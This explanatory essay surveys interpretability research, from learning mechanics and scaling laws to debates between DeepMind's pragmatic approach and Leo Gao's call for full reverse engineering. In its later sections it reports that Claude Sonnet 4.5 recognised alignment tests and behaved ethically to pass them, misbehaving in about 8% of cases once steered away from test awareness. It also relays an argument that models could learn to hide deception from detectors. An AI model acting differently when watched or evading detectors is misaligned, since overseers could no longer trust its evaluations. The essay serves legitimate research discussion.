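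A more recent proposal is to study training itself. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Jamie Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a branch of physics for trained networks, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. Researchers already know the equation used to update the weights and can record every step, so the obstacle is the complexity of the result. The hope is that this theory will help explain the mechanisms inside networks much as evolution helps explain those inside organisms.

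Jamie Simon and colleagues compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and their own theory, learning mechanics, to physics. They expect the two to depend on each other and don't want to replace mechanistic interpretability. They say learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own, and they invite anyone who doubts this to try writing a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats by pixel brightness.

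But the theory might help reverse engineers judge when to trust their assumptions. Interpretability researchers usually assume that features correspond to directions in a network's activations, and that a circuit occupies only a small part of the network. A theory of training could show when gradient descent produces such networks. Reverse engineering can help theorists too. The discovery that networks use waves to do modular addition has already led theorists to study why.

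### Describing the whole instead of the parts

Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. Much of learning mechanics has a similar aim, as it concerns quantities that describe an entire network or training run. One example is a scaling law, which in its simplest form says that a network's loss falls as a power of its number of weights, *N*:

loss ≈ *a* × *N*^(−*b*)

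If *b* were 0.1, doubling the number of weights would cut the loss by about 7%, whatever circuits the network contained. Developers already use such laws to help allocate their computing budget, but they measure *b* from experiments because no theory can yet predict it reliably.

Theory has done better with the learning rate, the size of each step in training. Developers used to have to find a new value whenever they widened a network's layers. Theorists worked out how the rate should scale with width:

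η = η₀ × width^*c*

Here η₀ stays the same for every width, and the theory gives *c*. If *c* is −1, a network eight times as wide needs a learning rate one-eighth as large. Developers can therefore find η₀ on a small, cheap network and use it for a large one. They can do this without identifying any circuits in either network, so people can understand some important things about networks without reverse engineering them.

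Scaling laws leave out how a network reaches its answers. Averaging over the molecules of a gas loses little that matters because they are interchangeable, but a network's units have different roles. Two networks with the same loss may reach an answer in different ways. No scaling law could reveal whether a model that names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas first identifies that state as Texas.

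In *Two Views on the Cognitive Brain* (2021), the neuroscientists David Barack and John Krakauer contrast explanations based on particular neurons and their connections with explanations based on whole populations of neurons. They favour the population view for explaining cognition and treat the identity of individual neurons as secondary. On this view, the activity of 100 neurons at one moment is a point in a 100-dimensional space, and a computation is a path through that space.

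For example, suppose an animal has to remember whether to turn left or right. Let *x* be the activity of the neurons that favour left minus that of the neurons that favour right, in suitable units, and suppose that

d*x*/d*t* = *x* − *x*³

If a cue pushes *x* slightly above zero, *x* rises until it reaches 1, where its rate of change is zero. If the cue pushes *x* slightly below zero, it falls to −1. The population therefore keeps the decision after the cue has gone, and it resists disturbance. If something knocks *x* from 1 down to 0.6, the rate of change is 0.6 − 0.216 = 0.384, so *x* climbs back. The equation explains how the memory forms and why it lasts, and it would hold for any neurons that behaved this way.

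The lobster circuits are a good argument for explaining a network through its neurons' joint activity. Very different circuits can produce the same rhythm, so a list of one animal's synapses explains that animal's rhythm but may be wrong for another animal. A description of how the joint activity moves through its cycle could cover them all.

A reverse engineer can reply that the equation doesn't explain why *x* obeys it. To know what happens when a drug blocks one type of ion channel, we also have to know which neurons have that channel. Finding population-level patterns isn't enough either. For example, the six components Jonas and Kording found in the activity of the 6502 microprocessor didn't explain how it computes.

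In trained networks, the two kinds of explanation are hard to separate. Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction across many units, which makes it a property of a population. Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition describes movement around a circle that no single unit represents. They still worked backward to reach this account and tested it by removing frequencies. The population view changed what they counted as a part, but they still had to find the parts and establish what each one did.

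Claims about general patterns also depend on how researchers measure them. Jamie Simon and colleagues review evidence that language and vision models represent things in increasingly similar ways as they improve, which would encourage anyone looking for general laws. But they cite 2026 work showing that this convergence depends crucially on which measure of similarity is used.

### Settling for prediction and control

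The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta has argued that neuroscientists face a trade-off, because the models that best predict the activity of neurons tend to be too complex for people to understand. The first visual area of the brain provides an example. Many of its neurons respond to edges at a particular angle, and for decades scientists described the pattern of light each one prefers by a short formula, roughly

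exp(−(*x*² + *y*²)/2) × cos(2π*f*(*x* cos θ + *y* sin θ))

This formula describes a patch of stripes that fades away from the centre, where *x* and *y* give the position in the image, *f* sets how closely spaced the stripes are, and θ sets their angle. Anyone who knows it can see at once what happens if θ changes. According to Cao and Yamins, deep networks predict these neurons' responses substantially more accurately than the formula does, but nobody can work out what a network will do just by looking at its weights.

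If the aim is to predict how neurons will respond to an image, for instance to design a visual implant, the more accurate model is better, even if nobody understands how it works. But a network that nobody understands doesn't yet explain how the neurons recognise edges. It is still a useful starting point for finding out, because researchers have full access to the network.

Interpretability researchers have had a similar argument. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, wrote that years of effort had failed to provide insight into how AI behaves. They blamed a flawed assumption, roughly that a system as complex as a large model must contain mechanisms simple enough for people to follow. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, responded to a related complaint that the field had not led to major innovations.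 He pointed out that in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus built one of the best image classifiers of its day using a method for examining a network's internals, and that later discoveries about language models helped engineers design new architectures. These cases are evidence that the research is useful, but none of them required a full explanation of a network.

In late 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) says the team was disappointed by progress towards that goal, including its own. Sparse autoencoders still reproduced activations with substantial errors that showed no sign of going away. Networks compensated for parts that researchers removed, which made experiments hard to interpret. Models built to be interpretable did not seem to be becoming efficient enough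 to compete with the best ones. The team now starts with a practical problem, tries the simplest method first, and judges its work by whether it solves the problem.

Its leading example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour, and the rate of such behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers therefore took a pair of contrasting prompts, found the difference *v* between the activations they produced, and used it to make the model less aware that it was being tested:

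new activations = old activations − α × *v*

Here α controls the strength of the change. With this adjustment, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The researchers understood very little about what was happening inside the model, but they recovered some of the information the tests were supposed to provide. Sparse autoencoders had taken years to develop, but the directions found with them did no better than the one from a single pair of prompts.

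This is the best case for settling for control. A reverse engineer would ask whether the model misbehaves 8% of the time when it thinks nobody is testing it. Subtracting *v* might have reduced the model's suspicion, or it might have disturbed something else that normally prevents bad behaviour. The DeepMind team recognises this ambiguity as a core difficulty of such work.

### Full or partial understanding

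Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, answered the DeepMind team in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each value is a small and possibly misleading clue, whereas a debugger lets the programmer inspect the program as it runs and may expose several wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that people who repair software by changing settings until the problem disappears don't know when it will return, and that a fix is more likely to keep working on future models if people know why it works.

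Gao also points to fast progress. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model completes sentences such as the one about Mary and John. Their explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in all, and left out the ordinary layers. Gao says his team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units. He acknowledges that the comparison is not entirely fair, because his team trained new models to be easy to explain. He also reports that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation yet devised. He thinks this gives the field room to measure progress, but it also shows how far away full understanding is.

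One commenter on Gao's post objected that no person could hold in mind all the detail a large model has learned from the world. The commenter added that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might change the answer, and saw little reason to call the goal ambitious if it is only to give more reliable answers than other methods can. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the potential benefit justifies trying.

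Another commenter gave a stronger reason to keep trying to reverse engineer models. If developers train a model until a simple detector no longer flags deception, they may only teach the model to hide deception from that detector. A fuller explanation of the model might show what went wrong and where, and could be harder to evade. The argument is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that explanations of large models are good enough to provide that protection.

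A commenter on the DeepMind team's announcement questioned the team's demand for results within about ten years, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful and might never have developed them if they had needed to. Someone else replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. Both can be true. The DeepMind team calls full reverse engineering one bet among several and does not ask everyone to stop pursuing it.

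The two camps agree about method more than one would guess from their slogans. Gao proposes that researchers might explain only a small slice of an existing model's behaviour, and the DeepMind team counts a claim about a mechanism as progress when it correctly predicts the result of an experiment. To find out whether Claude's 8% was genuine, researchers would have to learn which later computations the subtraction changed and whether those computations normally restrain the model. They would be working backward from behaviour to mechanism, but only for one behaviour, and could leave most of the model unexplained.
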